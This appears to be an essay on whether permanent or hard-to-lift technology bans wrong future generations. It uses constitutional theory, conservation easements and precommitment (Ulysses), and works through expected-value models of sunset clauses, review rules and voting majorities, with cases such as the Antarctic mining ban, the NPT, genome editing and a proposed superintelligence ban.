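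Some defenders of rigid constitutions reply that later generations can always start a revolution. Tremmel calls this the most cynical argument of all, because people die in revolutions. He gives the example of Iran, whose constitution declares its Islamic character unalterable and whose authorities violently repressed mass protests that began in 2009. Later generations could likewise defy a technology ban that they had no lawful way to lift, but researchers would risk prison, and defiance is a poor substitute for being able to vote on the ban.

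The premise that later generations have not consented to a ban is weakest when the ban is easy to lift. If they know what they are giving up and a simple majority could end the ban, Paine and Madison can reasonably treat their silence as acceptance. If the ban has also stopped research, their silence is much weaker evidence of acceptance, because people cannot agree to do without a possible cure they have never heard of.

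The fourth premise is false for at least some bans. The Thirteenth Amendment permanently bans slavery and is very hard to repeal, but hardly anyone thinks it wrongs later Americans who would like to own slaves. It protects people from what a majority might do to them. A ban on an irreversible technology may be justified in a similar way if one generation's release of the technology would harm later generations that had no vote.

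### Binding by rule and binding by fact

People who release a technology irreversibly also decide for their successors, by changing the world instead of giving an order, and no later vote can undo the change. If someone uses a gene drive to eliminate a mosquito species, all later generations will live without it, whatever they would have chosen.

Jefferson's principle also applies to irreversible damage. He wrote that if people could make their land liable for their debts after death, they might "eat up the usufruct" of several generations to come, and irreversible damage can do the same. In one of his examples, earlier French kings have borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest takes all the rent from French land, and Jefferson says that the French need not pay. This remedy works only against debts and laws, however, because later generations cannot undo an extinction by refusing to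 accept it.

There is good reason to think an irreversible release violates later generations' sovereignty more than a ban does. A majority can lift an ordinary ban, and even an unamendable one will collapse if enough people defy it, but even unanimous agreement could not undo an irreversible release. A harmful release may also take away choices that have little to do with the technology. A ban on one way of controlling insects leaves farmers with other ways, but a release that wiped out pollinating insects would restrict what anyone could grow.

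On the other side, being under someone's command seems to be a separate wrong from losing an option. If a landslide blocks the only road from a village to the coast, the villagers cannot get there, but nobody has claimed authority over them. Suppose instead that a duke closed the road two centuries ago and the police still arrest anyone who uses it. The villagers can then object to how other people treat them, as well as to losing their route to the coast. Unlike releasing a technology, banning it requires living officials to punish living people, perhaps for the sake of a judgement that most of them no longer share.

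But comparing release to the landslide is too favourable to release, because nobody caused the landslide. A duke who blew up the road would have imposed his will on the villagers more effectively than one who closed it. Most villagers would probably prefer the closure, since they could campaign to end it.

A command can be worse than an obstacle if it treats some people as inferior. If the duke had closed the road only to Catholics, he would have insulted them in a way that blowing it up would not have. A technology ban that applies equally to everyone, including those who impose it, does not insult anyone in this way, but one that let a few states keep the technology might. Many governments make this complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons.

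Being commanded by an earlier generation is therefore a real wrong, but if successors can lift the ban, it seems a smaller wrong than a harmful release that cannot be undone. It is much more serious if successors cannot lift the ban, because they then have no lawful way to escape the order.

The comparison also changes if the release does good. The people who eradicated smallpox decided for all later generations, and almost nobody would want to reverse that decision. Every generation changes the world permanently in some ways, so doing this cannot be wrong in itself. It is wrong only if it takes away something that later generations have reason to want, and judging that requires considering their welfare as well as their sovereignty.

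A generation's sovereignty has another limit when the banned act is irreversible. Suppose five generations in turn inherit a ban that a simple majority can lift. If the second generation lifts it and releases the technology, the third, fourth and fifth have no choice left. All five can have a choice only if none of the first four releases it. A generation therefore cannot claim that release is its own affair, as it might claim about its taxes. It can claim an equal say in whether to keep waiting, but releasing the technology takes that say away from every later generation.

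The sovereignty objection does not apply to the worst outcome. If a release killed everyone, no later generation would exist to complain that others had chosen its rules. The case against risking extinction has to rest on other grounds, such as the deaths of everyone then alive and the loss of all the lives that would have followed.

### The duty to conserve options

In her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations*, the international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss proposed a general principle that each generation should conserve the diversity of the natural and cultural resources it inherits, so that it does not unduly restrict later generations' options for solving their problems and satisfying their own values.

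Supporters of a ban can cite this principle against releasing a gene drive. A gene drive that eliminated a species would permanently reduce natural diversity, and future generations might have wanted the species for reasons that nobody can guess today.

Opponents of a permanent ban can cite the same principle. Scientific knowledge is arguably part of a society's cultural resources, and Brown Weiss accepted that new technology could help conserve options by providing substitutes for depleted resources. If a later generation faces a crop disease and an earlier one has banned the only technique that would produce resistant plants, the ban has restricted the later generation's options.

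Brown Weiss also thought that principles of this kind should not require one generation to predict the values of another. Anyone who irreversibly releases a technology or permanently bans it makes such a prediction, by assuming that successors will be willing to live with it or content without it.

Counting options does not resolve the disagreement. Release adds the option of using a technology but removes the option of a world without it, while an unliftable ban preserves that world and removes the option of using the technology. The word "unduly" leaves open which option matters more, so someone has to decide. The principle more clearly supports a restriction that successors can lift, especially if research continues, because that keeps both options available for longer.

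Many constitutions already restrict later generations to protect them. Tremmel cites a 2018 study by Dirth, which found that the constitutions of 120 countries refer to environmental protection for posterity or to sustainable development. Dirth counted 37 cases that explicitly mention future generations. Some of these provisions are only statements of policy. Where they are binding and hard to amend, later generations who disagree about what needs protecting will have to overcome a rule their predecessors wrote on their behalf.

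### Perpetual conservation easements

Conservation easements in American property law are a close parallel to permanent technology bans. A landowner gives or sells to a government body or charity the right to prevent specified uses of the land, usually building. The restriction binds every later owner and is usually meant to last forever.

In *The Illusion of Perpetuity and the Preservation of Privately Owned Lands*, Mahoney (2004) finds it odd that people admire permanent limits on developing land. American law is usually suspicious of owners who try to control land after they have given it up. For example, no state now recognises the fee tail, an old form of ownership designed to keep land within one family. Yet an owner who permanently forbids development is praised for protecting the land, while a farmer who keeps growing crops on it is not.

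Mahoney mainly argues that later generations will have good reasons to reconsider. Water suppliers have bought large areas near cities to keep their water clean. New York City did so in the Catskills because a filtration plant would have cost $6–8 billion, but that reason could disappear if filtration became cheaper. In Danby, Vermont, a company wanted to mine calcium carbonate from beneath a mountain. Residents objected to the explosions, but paper makers could use the mineral in place of wood fibre and save large numbers of trees. Preserved land also changes without human help. Beetles had killed or were killing the spruce on nearly four million acres of Alaska's Kenai Peninsula.

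Mahoney distinguishes the physical difficulty of reversing a decision from the institutional difficulty. This is close to the distinction between binding by fact and binding by rule. Physical changes are sometimes easier to undo than people expect. Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper, among others, treated dams as a typical irreversible development, but by 2002 Americans were decommissioning dams faster than they were building them.

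Institutions can be harder to change. The Florida constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the responsible board before the state can dispose of certain conservation land. A charity that exists to save scenic views may refuse to release land even for another environmental purpose. Under an influential summary of American property law, a court should release land from a conservation easement only if the easement can no longer serve any conservation purpose.

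A decision to leave land undeveloped can even be physically irreversible. Mahoney imagines that the builders of Chartres Cathedral had decided to keep the site as pasture. Nobody today could reverse that decision by building an equivalent cathedral, because some of the medieval craftsmen's techniques are lost. By contrast, a town that decides not to build a strip mall can build one later and lose very little.

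Mahoney also notes that supporters of easements answer worries about outdated restrictions by saying that someone will lift an easement if circumstances justify it, which is in tension with their promise to landowners of permanent protection. Supporters of permanent technology bans face the same difficulty if they tell the public that the danger is gone for good but tell critics that any future parliament can repeal the ban, because each claim weakens the other.

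Mahoney quotes two defenders of easements, Federico Cheever and Nancy McLaughlin, who find the dead-hand objection ironic because they think development is much more likely to reduce the choices of future generations. David Farrier similarly argued that conserving land keeps more choices open, since most development is substantially irreversible. Supporters of technology bans make the same argument about release. Mahoney accepts that nobody can bring back an extinct species, but denies that preserving land is always easier to reverse than developing it.

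McLaughlin has another answer, that perpetual easements should not be completely rigid. McLaughlin (2005), in *Rethinking the Perpetual Nature of Conservation Easements*, argues that courts should apply cy pres, a doctrine that lets them redirect a charitable gift when its original purpose no longer makes sense. Courts could then modify or end an easement whose public benefits no longer justified enforcing it. McLaughlin and Machlis (2008), in *Protecting the Public Interest and Investment in Conservation*, add that easements are public or charitable assets. They think judges would discourage future donations by treating easements like private agreements between neighbours.

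Cy pres addresses forgone welfare better than it addresses sovereignty. A judge can end an easement that has stopped doing good, but successors who want something different still have to persuade the judge that the public benefit has gone. They cannot end it by majority vote under this doctrine, though a government with the power to take land for public use may be able to buy out the restriction. Cy pres also removes some of the perpetuity that made easements attractive. A technology ban with a similar procedure would have a built-in way to lift it, so in that sense it would no longer be permanent.

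In *Conservation Easements Perpetuity and Beyond*, McLaughlin (2007) herself warns that perpetual protection is not appropriate in all circumstances and explores non-perpetual easements.

The parallel is imperfect because an easement restricts a single property, whose owner agreed to the restriction and often received money or a tax deduction for it. If the easement turns out to be a mistake, people can usually build somewhere else, and they may be able to see from neighbouring land what the restriction has prevented. A worldwide ban on a technology binds people who never agreed to it and leaves nowhere to see the technology in use. A mistaken ban would therefore do more harm than a mistaken easement and be harder to notice, although a mistaken release could also do far more damage than a badly placed housing estate.

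## When successors may judge worse

If successors learn the truth about a technology and act on it, a ban that nobody can lift is never better than waiting. But successors might lift a ban they should have kept. Someone who expects this has a reason to prevent them from lifting it.

### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the song of the sirens, which lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and not to release him until they have passed the island, however much he begs.

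The social theorist Jon Elster made the story of Ulysses a standard example of precommitment in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Ulysses knew he was weak, so he could reach indirectly a result that a perfectly rational person would reach directly. Elster suggested that a society might do the same, for instance by holding elections only every few years so that voters cannot act on every impulse.

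The American judge David Brewer made a similar comparison when he remarked that the Constitution is supposed to protect "Peter sober from Peter drunk". Law & Liberty's *There's No Such Thing as a Constitutional Free Lunch* uses the phrase to answer the dead-hand objection, on the grounds that a constitution would not prevent rash acts if a majority could change it as easily as an ordinary law. Consani notes in *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy* that Friedrich Hayek defended constitutions in the 1960s as an appeal from the people drunk to the people sober.

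Stephen Holmes defended constitutional limits differently in *Precommitment and the paradox of democracy*, a 1988 book chapter. Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* that, for Holmes, people cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If they could reopen the voting rules whenever they lost a vote, no vote would settle anything. Making those rules hard to change therefore helps later generations govern themselves. In *Passions and Constraint*, a review of Holmes's 1995 book of the same name, St. John likewise says that Holmes bases his case for limits on the majority on their value to democracy rather than on individual rights.

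Holmes's argument supports permanent rules about elections better than permanent bans on technologies, because people can govern themselves without a rule about gene drives. His argument applies more to a ban on something that might kill everyone than to a ban on gene drives, since later generations cannot decide anything if they never exist.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that choosing a voting procedure is not really precommitment, because it rules out no particular decision. He also thought the comparison with Ulysses fails for societies. Ulysses is calm when he gives the order and bewitched when he wants to revoke it, so he knows which of his wishes to trust. A later majority that wants to repeal a law may simply disagree with the majority that passed it, and there is no reason to treat the earlier opinion as the society's true one. Societies do sometimes panic, but Waldron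 thought a rule delaying decisions would be enough to deal with that.

Elster came to accept much of this criticism. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster considers this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He adds that even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. He also argues that part of an individual's self can plan for the long term and restrain the rest, while no group in society has a similar claim to speak for everyone.

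Seip's remark fits technology bans well. The people who make a ban may feel no temptation to release the technology, and most of them could be dead before anyone seriously tries to lift the ban. Unlike Ulysses, who could thank his crew the next day, successors who never get the technology may never find out whether they should be grateful.

The chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza, who cited the kings of Persia in the Book of Daniel as rulers with no power to repeal an established law. The story counts against binding rulers this way. King Darius's officials persuade him to sign a decree forbidding prayer to any god or man but him for thirty days. When his minister Daniel breaks it, Darius spends the day looking for a way to save him, fails, and has to throw him to the lions. Daniel survives only by a miracle. Darius judged better after signing the decree than before,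 but the decree stopped him from acting on that judgement.

Kis tries to defend precommitment without assuming that later people are less rational. One procedure may be more likely than another to produce correct decisions, whoever uses it. Kis thinks, for example, that representative government is more likely to do this than direct popular votes. People of any generation would then have a reason to commit themselves to the better procedure. This argument works even if successors are excellent judges, but it supports only binding them to a good way of deciding about a technology, not making the decision for them.

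### Reasons to expect worse or better judgement

Supporters of an unliftable ban need to show that something will impair their successors' judgment, as the sirens' song impaired Ulysses's. Competitive pressure is probably the best candidate. A government that would keep a ban on its merits may lift it for fear that a rival will develop the technology first. Delaying repeal works well against panic but poorly against competitive pressure, because rivalry between states can last for decades.

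Companies that would profit from a technology may gain influence over the regulators who assess it. The people it would harm may not be born yet, so they can't lobby against it.

Memory of the danger can fade too, and a successful ban makes this more likely by preventing the accidents that would remind people why the ban exists. China carried out the last nuclear test in the atmosphere in 1980, so nobody under forty-five was alive for one. Legislators who have never seen a technology cause harm may conclude that the old warnings were exaggerated, even if the ban is what prevented the harm.

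Changes in values are harder to classify. Successors might care less about wild species or about risks to foreigners, and the people who made the ban would call that a decline. But people have often seen decline in changes that their descendants now approve of. The Corwin Amendment, for example, would have protected slavery from later Americans with better values than its supporters. If successors disagree with the makers of a ban about values rather than facts, calling the successors' decision a mistake assumes that the makers' values were right.

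The main reason to expect successors to judge better is that they will have seen how similar technologies turned out and, provided that research has continued, will probably know more about this one. This evidence would help them even if they were no wiser than we are. Someone of average judgement who knows whether a bridge will hold can make a better decision about crossing it than a wise person who does not.

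Moral progress is less certain. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on how present choices could affect the very long-term future, argues that people may never discover what is good, or may discover it and not care. A dictator might even choose not to find out, to avoid having to change. The essay considers the hopeful argument that very rich societies would spend most of their wealth on moral aims, because additional luxuries would mean less and less to them. It replies that those aims might be mistaken, and that some selfish desires, such as the desire to be richer than everyone else, have no limit when many people share them.

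Successors could also understand a technology's dangers better than anyone today and still find the technology harder to resist. Research that shows how it could cure a disease, for example, may also show how to make a weapon from it.

### A similar dispute about human survival

Philosophers have also discussed the judgement of later generations in relation to human extinction. William MacAskill has argued that people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good or bad on balance should still want to prevent extinction, because humanity could choose to end later but could not reverse extinction. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that preserving people's ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer the future accordingly has great option value.

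Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz think that this option is worth little. Their example is space colonisation, which later generations could decline to pursue if they concluded that it would cause more suffering than happiness. They argue that people with good enough values to decline would probably colonise space in a fairly good way anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures in which indifferent or malicious agents hold power, and those agents would not use the option.

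Lukas Gloor similarly argues that thoughtful altruists who are willing to change course would already have averted most bad futures. He worries more that events will pass a point of no return before such people gain control. He still thinks the option has some value, partly because later generations will know more about the world.

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a forum post, argues that people in a dystopia probably couldn't reflect carefully and coordinate to end their civilisation, because if they could, it would be hard to explain how things had become so bad. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a philosophy thesis, sorts possible futures by whether people can change course and whether they want to. The option has value only if both are true, and at least one is false in most of the futures that people fear.

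These papers are about the value of keeping humanity alive so that later people can decide whether it should continue, not about technology bans. But part of their reasoning applies to bans, because an option to lift a ban is also valuable only to people who are able and willing to use it well. If bad values and high stakes tend to occur together, successors' average reliability will be a misleading measure.

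Other steps in the argument do not carry over to bans. In the dispute about survival, bad successors do harm by failing to use the option to stop, whereas under a ban they would do harm by using the option to release the technology. Successors who are merely lazy or disorganised would leave a dangerous technology banned, which is the right result. As a comment on the forum post says, option value also brings option disvalue, because people may use the option badly.

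Wise successors would still have a use for the option if a technology is banned. Wisdom alone cannot make a dangerous technology safe, and they cannot enjoy the benefits of a safe one until they lift the ban. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's further claim, that wise successors would have little use for the option because their future would probably be good without it, therefore does not hold for a banned technology. If successors are wise, the option in the worked example is worth the full 80.

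The forum post recommends putting some effort into improving the future people will have if they survive. It does not conclude that anyone should make extinction more likely. The equivalent for bans would be to try improving successors' judgement before deciding to take the choice away from them.

### How reliable successors need to be

The worked example can show how good successors' judgement has to be. Let p be the chance that the technology is good, G the gain if it is good, and L the harm if it is bad. Let m be the chance that successors refuse a good technology, and e the chance that they lift the ban on a bad one.

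If the technology is good, successors obtain G with probability 1 − m. If it is bad, they suffer L with probability e. An unliftable ban is worth 0, so leaving the choice open is better when

p(1 − m)G > (1 − p)eL

With p = 0.8, G = 100, L = 3,000 and m = 0.1, the left side is 72 and the right side is 600 × e. Leaving the choice open is therefore better than an unliftable ban only if successors would lift the ban on a bad technology less than 12% of the time (e < 0.12).

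Raising m by one percentage point causes a loss of 0.8, while raising e by one point causes a loss of 6. If successors were equally likely to make either mistake, they would have to judge correctly about 88% of the time.

The limit on e depends heavily on the other figures. The table lists this limit for several values of p and L, with G still at 100 and m at 0.1.

| Chance the technology is good | Harm of 300 | Harm of 3,000 | Harm of 30,000 |
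|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 80% | No limit | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 95% | No limit | 0.57 | 0.057 |

"No limit" means leaving the choice open is better even if successors would always release a bad technology. When the harm is 30,000, even quite reliable successors may not be reliable enough to justify leaving the choice open. The earlier comparison, which assumed perfect successors, left out this argument for a ban that can't be lifted.

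### Repeated reviews

Successors may review a ban many times. Suppose the technology is bad and each review has an independent 2% chance of wrongly lifting the ban. The chance that at least one of n reviews does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. In the next table, m stays at 0.1 for all the reviews together.

| Number of reviews | Chance of wrongly lifting the ban | Worth of leaving the choice open |
|---|---|---|
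| 1 | 2.0% | 60 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 37 |
| 6 | 11.4% | 4 |
| 7 | 13.2% | −7 |
| 35 | 50.7% | −232 |

If successors reviewed a bad technology every ten years and judged it correctly 98% of the time, their total chance of having made a mistake would pass 12% at the seventh review. That would make them too unreliable after seventy years.

Reviews also give successors more chances to accept a good technology. If they had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing it at each review, they would almost certainly accept it by the third. The limit on e would then rise to 0.133, and the total would exceed that limit at the eighth review. But adding reviews doesn't always help. With these figures, one review is worth 60 and two are worth 55, ignoring any benefits lost to delay. If successors wrongly refused a good technology half the time, two reviews would be worth 36 and one only 28.

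Successors can reverse a wrong refusal at the next review, unlike a wrong release. Suppose the technology's benefit of 100 would arrive evenly over ten periods. If successors refuse it once and accept it one period later, they lose 10. If they release a bad technology, they suffer the full loss of 3,000, whatever later reviewers decide. The difference is smaller if researchers lose their skills during the delay or if people die for lack of the technology.

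Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a closely related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one example, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, so the group acts too often even if each member is careful. If ten laboratories each had a 2% chance of mistakenly releasing a bad technology, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 18%.

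Reviews at different times produce the same pattern, because a single decision to release overrides every earlier refusal. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what others in the group have concluded. Later reviewers can do this by treating earlier refusals as evidence against the technology. In the worked example, the technology has an 80% chance of being good before any review. If each review wrongly refuses a good technology 10% of the time and wrongly accepts a bad one 2% of the time, one refusal lowers that chance to 29%, and two lower it to 4%. A third legislature inclined to lift the ban should then ask what it knows that the others did not, such as new evidence. The refusals are much weaker evidence if the earlier legislatures renewed the ban out of habit.

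### When successors make the same mistakes

Repeated reviews are less dangerous if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in one future out of ten, experts all accept a misleading theory, which gives each review a 20% chance of wrongly lifting the ban. In the other nine, reviewers never make this mistake. The overall chance of wrongly lifting the ban at the first review is still 2%, but the chance of doing so within seven reviews is only 7.9%. It can never exceed 10%, so it stays below the 12% limit.

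Shared errors also have a disadvantage, because if every legislature refuses a good technology for the same bad reason, later reviews will not correct the mistake. A single bad period can matter more than a low average suggests. If six reviews each have a 1% chance of wrongly lifting the ban and a seventh, perhaps held during a war, has a 10% chance, the chance that the ban is wrongly lifted at some point is about 15%.

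Errors may also be most likely when the harm would be greatest. Suppose that the harm is equally likely to be 1,000 or 5,000, which still averages 3,000. Successors have a 2% chance of wrongly lifting the ban if the harm is 1,000 and a 20% chance if it is 5,000, perhaps because the more destructive version would also make a better weapon. The average chance is 11%, just below the limit. But the expected loss is

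0.2 × (0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 5,000) = 102

which is more than the expected gain of 72. An unliftable ban would be better, although a calculation from the averages favours leaving the choice open. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's worry about who controls the worst futures applies to bans in this form.

### Who would obey the ban

The calculations so far assume that successors obey a ban they cannot lift. But the least reliable successors are probably the most likely to ignore it. A careful legislature might forgo a weapon because a parliament permanently banned it a century earlier, but a dictator who wants the weapon will not.

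Suppose there is an 80% chance that successors will be careful and make no mistakes, and a 20% chance that they will be reckless and release the technology whatever the evidence. With a harm of 3,000, the choice is worth 80 if they are careful and −520 if they are reckless, so leaving it open is worth 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 520 = −40. A permanent ban that everyone obeyed would be better, at 0. But if reckless successors had a 50% chance of breaking the ban, it would be worth −52, which is worse than leaving the choice open. The two options are equal when the chance of reckless successors breaking the ban is about 38%.

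Losing the skills to build a technology might restrain even reckless successors, but it would also hold back careful ones. A ban's makers could also create a powerful body to enforce it, and that body might do harm. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction from biological weapons but makes the future 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. On those figures, the world would be better off accepting the risk.

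### Whether today's decision-makers are more reliable

Anyone who binds successors because of their poor judgement has to explain why today's judgement is better. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Ulysses at least knew what the Sirens' song would do, because the sorceress Circe had told him. People who ban a new technology have no such adviser, and usually know less about it than their successors will.

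The people who write a ban may also be under pressure. An accident can frighten a legislature into banning more than it should, and companies may lobby for a ban on a technology that would compete with theirs. If a society judges better at some times than at others, it might write the ban when its judgment is worse.

The threshold also depends on today's estimates, which could be wrong. If people believe that the technology has a 50% chance of being good and would do 3,000 of harm if bad, they will bind any successors whose chance of wrongly lifting the ban is above 3%. If the true chance is 95% and the true harm is 300, no successors could be unreliable enough to justify binding them. The case for waiting starts from uncertainty about whether the technology is good, and people who pass a permanent ban have to be confident that they have judged that uncertainty correctly.

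Supporters of a ban can reply that people today could foresee that an arms race would distort their successors' judgement, without knowing much about the technology or being better judges of everything. In the same way, a person at a party can know that they will drive badly after a bottle of wine, even if they know nothing about the road home.

This is a good reply where the temptation is predictable. Someone who gives their keys to a friend loses little, because driving drunk is always a mistake. But in the worked example, releasing the technology would be right in four cases out of five. To justify taking that choice away completely, today's decision-makers need to know that the temptation exists and roughly how often it would lead to a wrong release.

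### Commitment and flexibility

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), the economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos study how tightly someone should limit their own future spending. Later, the person will know how much they need to spend, but they will also be tempted to spend too much. Nobody else can verify the need, so if a rule allowed extra spending in emergencies, they could get around it by making one up.

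They found that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. Under certain conditions on how needs vary, that minimum is all the rule requires. For example, someone with an income of 100 might have to save at least 30 and be free to spend the rest. They could then pay for most repairs to a leaking roof, but could never spend more than 70, however tempted they were. The rule needs no upper limit on saving because temptation always pushes towards spending. Stronger temptation makes the minimum bind more often, which leaves less flexibility.

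For a technology that people can introduce gradually, this suggests limiting its scale instead of banning it. Successors could decide whether to run small trials but could not exceed a fixed size, even if they claimed to have good reasons. Such a limit would sometimes stop them from expanding a safe technology, just as the saver sometimes cannot afford a necessary repair.

The result is less useful for release as defined here, which is close to all or nothing. If no intermediate amount is safe, the only possible rules are to leave the choice open or to forbid release, and which is better depends on the same comparison between 72 and 600 × e. The model also assumes that the rule-maker has the right long-term aims and knows how strong the temptation will be. People dispute both assumptions in the case of technology bans.

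The saver can also be sure that temptation will lead to spending too much, not too little, whereas successors may be too cautious as well as too eager. A limit on release doesn't help successors who refuse a good technology, and an unliftable ban makes that refusal certain.

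## Bans written so that they can be lifted

Drafters can write a ban that falls between one nobody can lift and a moratorium that ends within a year or two. They can specify what happens if their successors do nothing, who may lift the ban, what majority and evidence are required to lift it, and whether research may continue until then.

### If successors do nothing

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. A review clause requires or permits people to reconsider a rule that otherwise stays in force. Which clause a ban contains matters mainly because later legislatures may not act, since legislatures are busy and sometimes deadlocked.

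Suppose that successors in the worked example fail to act 30% of the time, and otherwise learn the truth and choose correctly. If they fail to act under a sunset clause, the ban lapses and somebody releases the technology, whether it is good or bad. If they fail to act under a standing ban with a review clause, nobody gets the technology. With a harm of 3,000, releasing it blindly is worth −520 on average, so the two designs are worth:

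sunset clause: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × (−520) = −100

standing ban: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 0 = 56

With a harm of 300, blind release is worth 20 on average. The sunset clause is then worth 62, and the standing ban is still worth 56.

The gap between the designs is the chance of inaction multiplied by the average value of release, so changing the 30% chance of inaction changes the size of the gap but never which design is better. A sunset clause suits a technology that looks good on present evidence, and a standing ban with review suits one that looks bad. People may still have reason to hold back a technology that looks good, since waiting was better than release even when the harm was only 300.

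The sunset clause does worse if successors have to renew the ban several times. In the next table, they have an independent 30% chance of failing to act on each date, and losses from delay are not counted.

| Decision dates | Sunset, harm of 300 | Sunset, harm of 3,000 | Standing ban, either harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | −100 | 56 |
| 2 | 49 | −226 | 73 |
| 3 | 41 | −314 | 78 |

Under a sunset clause, successors have to act on every date to keep a bad technology banned, while under a standing ban they have to act only once to allow a good one. With two or more dates, the standing ban is therefore better even for the technology that looks good. But this assumes that a failure to act on one date doesn't make failure on the next more likely. If the same deadlock lasted through every date, the figures would stay at 62 and 56 however many dates there were. Much legislative inertia probably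 does last, so I would still prefer a sunset clause for a promising technology, especially if delay is harmful.

A lapse may also alarm a legislature into acting. Suppose that only one lapse in ten leads to release, and in the other nine the legislature notices in time, restores the ban and then decides correctly. The sunset clause is then worth 62 even with a harm of 3,000, which is more than the standing ban is worth. Legislatures might act in time this often if the technology takes years to build, but this is much less likely with a gene drive that a laboratory has ready.

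Successors may also fail to renew a ban more often than they fail to lift one. Companies that hope to sell a technology will remind legislators to lift a ban, while people whom a release would harm may not know that a renewal date is coming. With a harm of 3,000 and no chance of restoring a lapsed ban, the sunset clause matches the standing ban's 56 only if successors fail to renew a ban on a bad technology at most 4% of the time.

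### How large a majority

Requiring a larger majority makes a wrong release less likely and a wrong refusal more likely. Suppose nine people vote on whether to lift the ban, and each independently judges the technology correctly 80% of the time. The table shows the value of the choice under different voting rules.

| Votes needed to lift | Harm of 300 | Harm of 3,000 | Harm of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
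| 5 of 9 | 77 | 67 | −39 |
| 6 of 9 | 73 | 71 | 55 |
| 7 of 9 | 59 | 59 | 57 |
| 9 of 9 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

A simple majority is best when the harm is 300, and a larger majority is best when the harm is greater. But unanimity is a poor rule in every column, because nine people who are each right 80% of the time will all vote for a good technology only 13% of the time.

Real voters discuss the evidence and make some of the same mistakes, so they would agree more often than this. Unanimity would therefore be less of an obstacle than in the table, and a simple majority would be less reliable. Requiring unanimity among states has another drawback, because a government that thinks a ban should end can withhold its vote until others pay for it.

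### The ban on Antarctic mining

The 1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty forbids any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, although many people believe it expires in 2048. If nobody acts that year, mining will remain illegal.

The procedure for lifting the ban changes in 2048. Until then, the ban can end only with the agreement of all the Consultative Parties, the states that have a vote in Antarctic affairs. From January 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, any one of them can call a review conference. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties, if that majority includes three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. The amendment takes effect once three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26 original ones.

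Any of those 26 states could therefore block an amendment by refusing to ratify it. The United States insisted on a right to withdraw if an adopted amendment stalls for three years, which limits this veto. This right prevents a single state that opposes mining from holding the others to the ban forever, but a state that wants to mine can use it only after a large majority has voted for change.

An amendment to lift the protocol's ban on mining must come with binding rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable and under what conditions. Nobody has to prove that mining is harmless. This requirement seems sensible where the danger comes from unregulated use, but it would not be enough for a technology that might be catastrophic even under good rules.

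### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. At the end of that term, the parties were to meet and decide by majority whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty did not list termination as an option or specify what would happen if no majority agreed.

In 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, without a vote. Some states without nuclear weapons had wanted a series of fixed extensions, because each renewal would have given them a chance to press the nuclear powers to disarm. They lost that leverage once the treaty had no end date. A renewal date can therefore be valuable to the weaker parties even if nobody expects to learn anything new before it arrives.

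The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's original 25-year term let the governments of 1995 decide the treaty's future. They extended it indefinitely, so the governments of 2020 did not get the same choice. A sunset clause cannot stop the first governments that reach its deadline from removing it. The parties still hold review conferences every five years and can leave on three months' notice, but they no longer have a set date for deciding whether the treaty should continue.

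### Heritable genome editing

In May 2025, three organisations that promote gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing, which means changing the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. They did not object to editing the cells of existing patients, whose children would not inherit the changes.

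A ten-year international moratorium could lapse before scientists have shown that the technique is safe. The danger is limited because many countries have their own laws against creating gene-edited children, and those laws would still apply.

Eric Lander and colleagues proposed a more detailed scheme in *Nature* in 2019. All countries would forbid heritable genome editing for a fixed period of perhaps five years, with laboratory research exempt as long as nobody started a pregnancy. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, evaluated the case openly and found a broad consensus in its society. They wrote that consensus did not mean unanimity, and that national authorities would have to judge whether it existed.

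This scheme combines a sunset clause with a standing rule. The complete prohibition ends by itself, but each country still has to act before anyone can use the technique there. A cautious country can also wait while others learn. That works only if one country's decision does not commit the rest, but edited genes would eventually cross borders, though much more slowly than a gene drive.

### Proposed bans on superintelligence

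The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place at least until two conditions are met. Scientists must have reached a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and the project must have strong public support, or "buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including many researchers.

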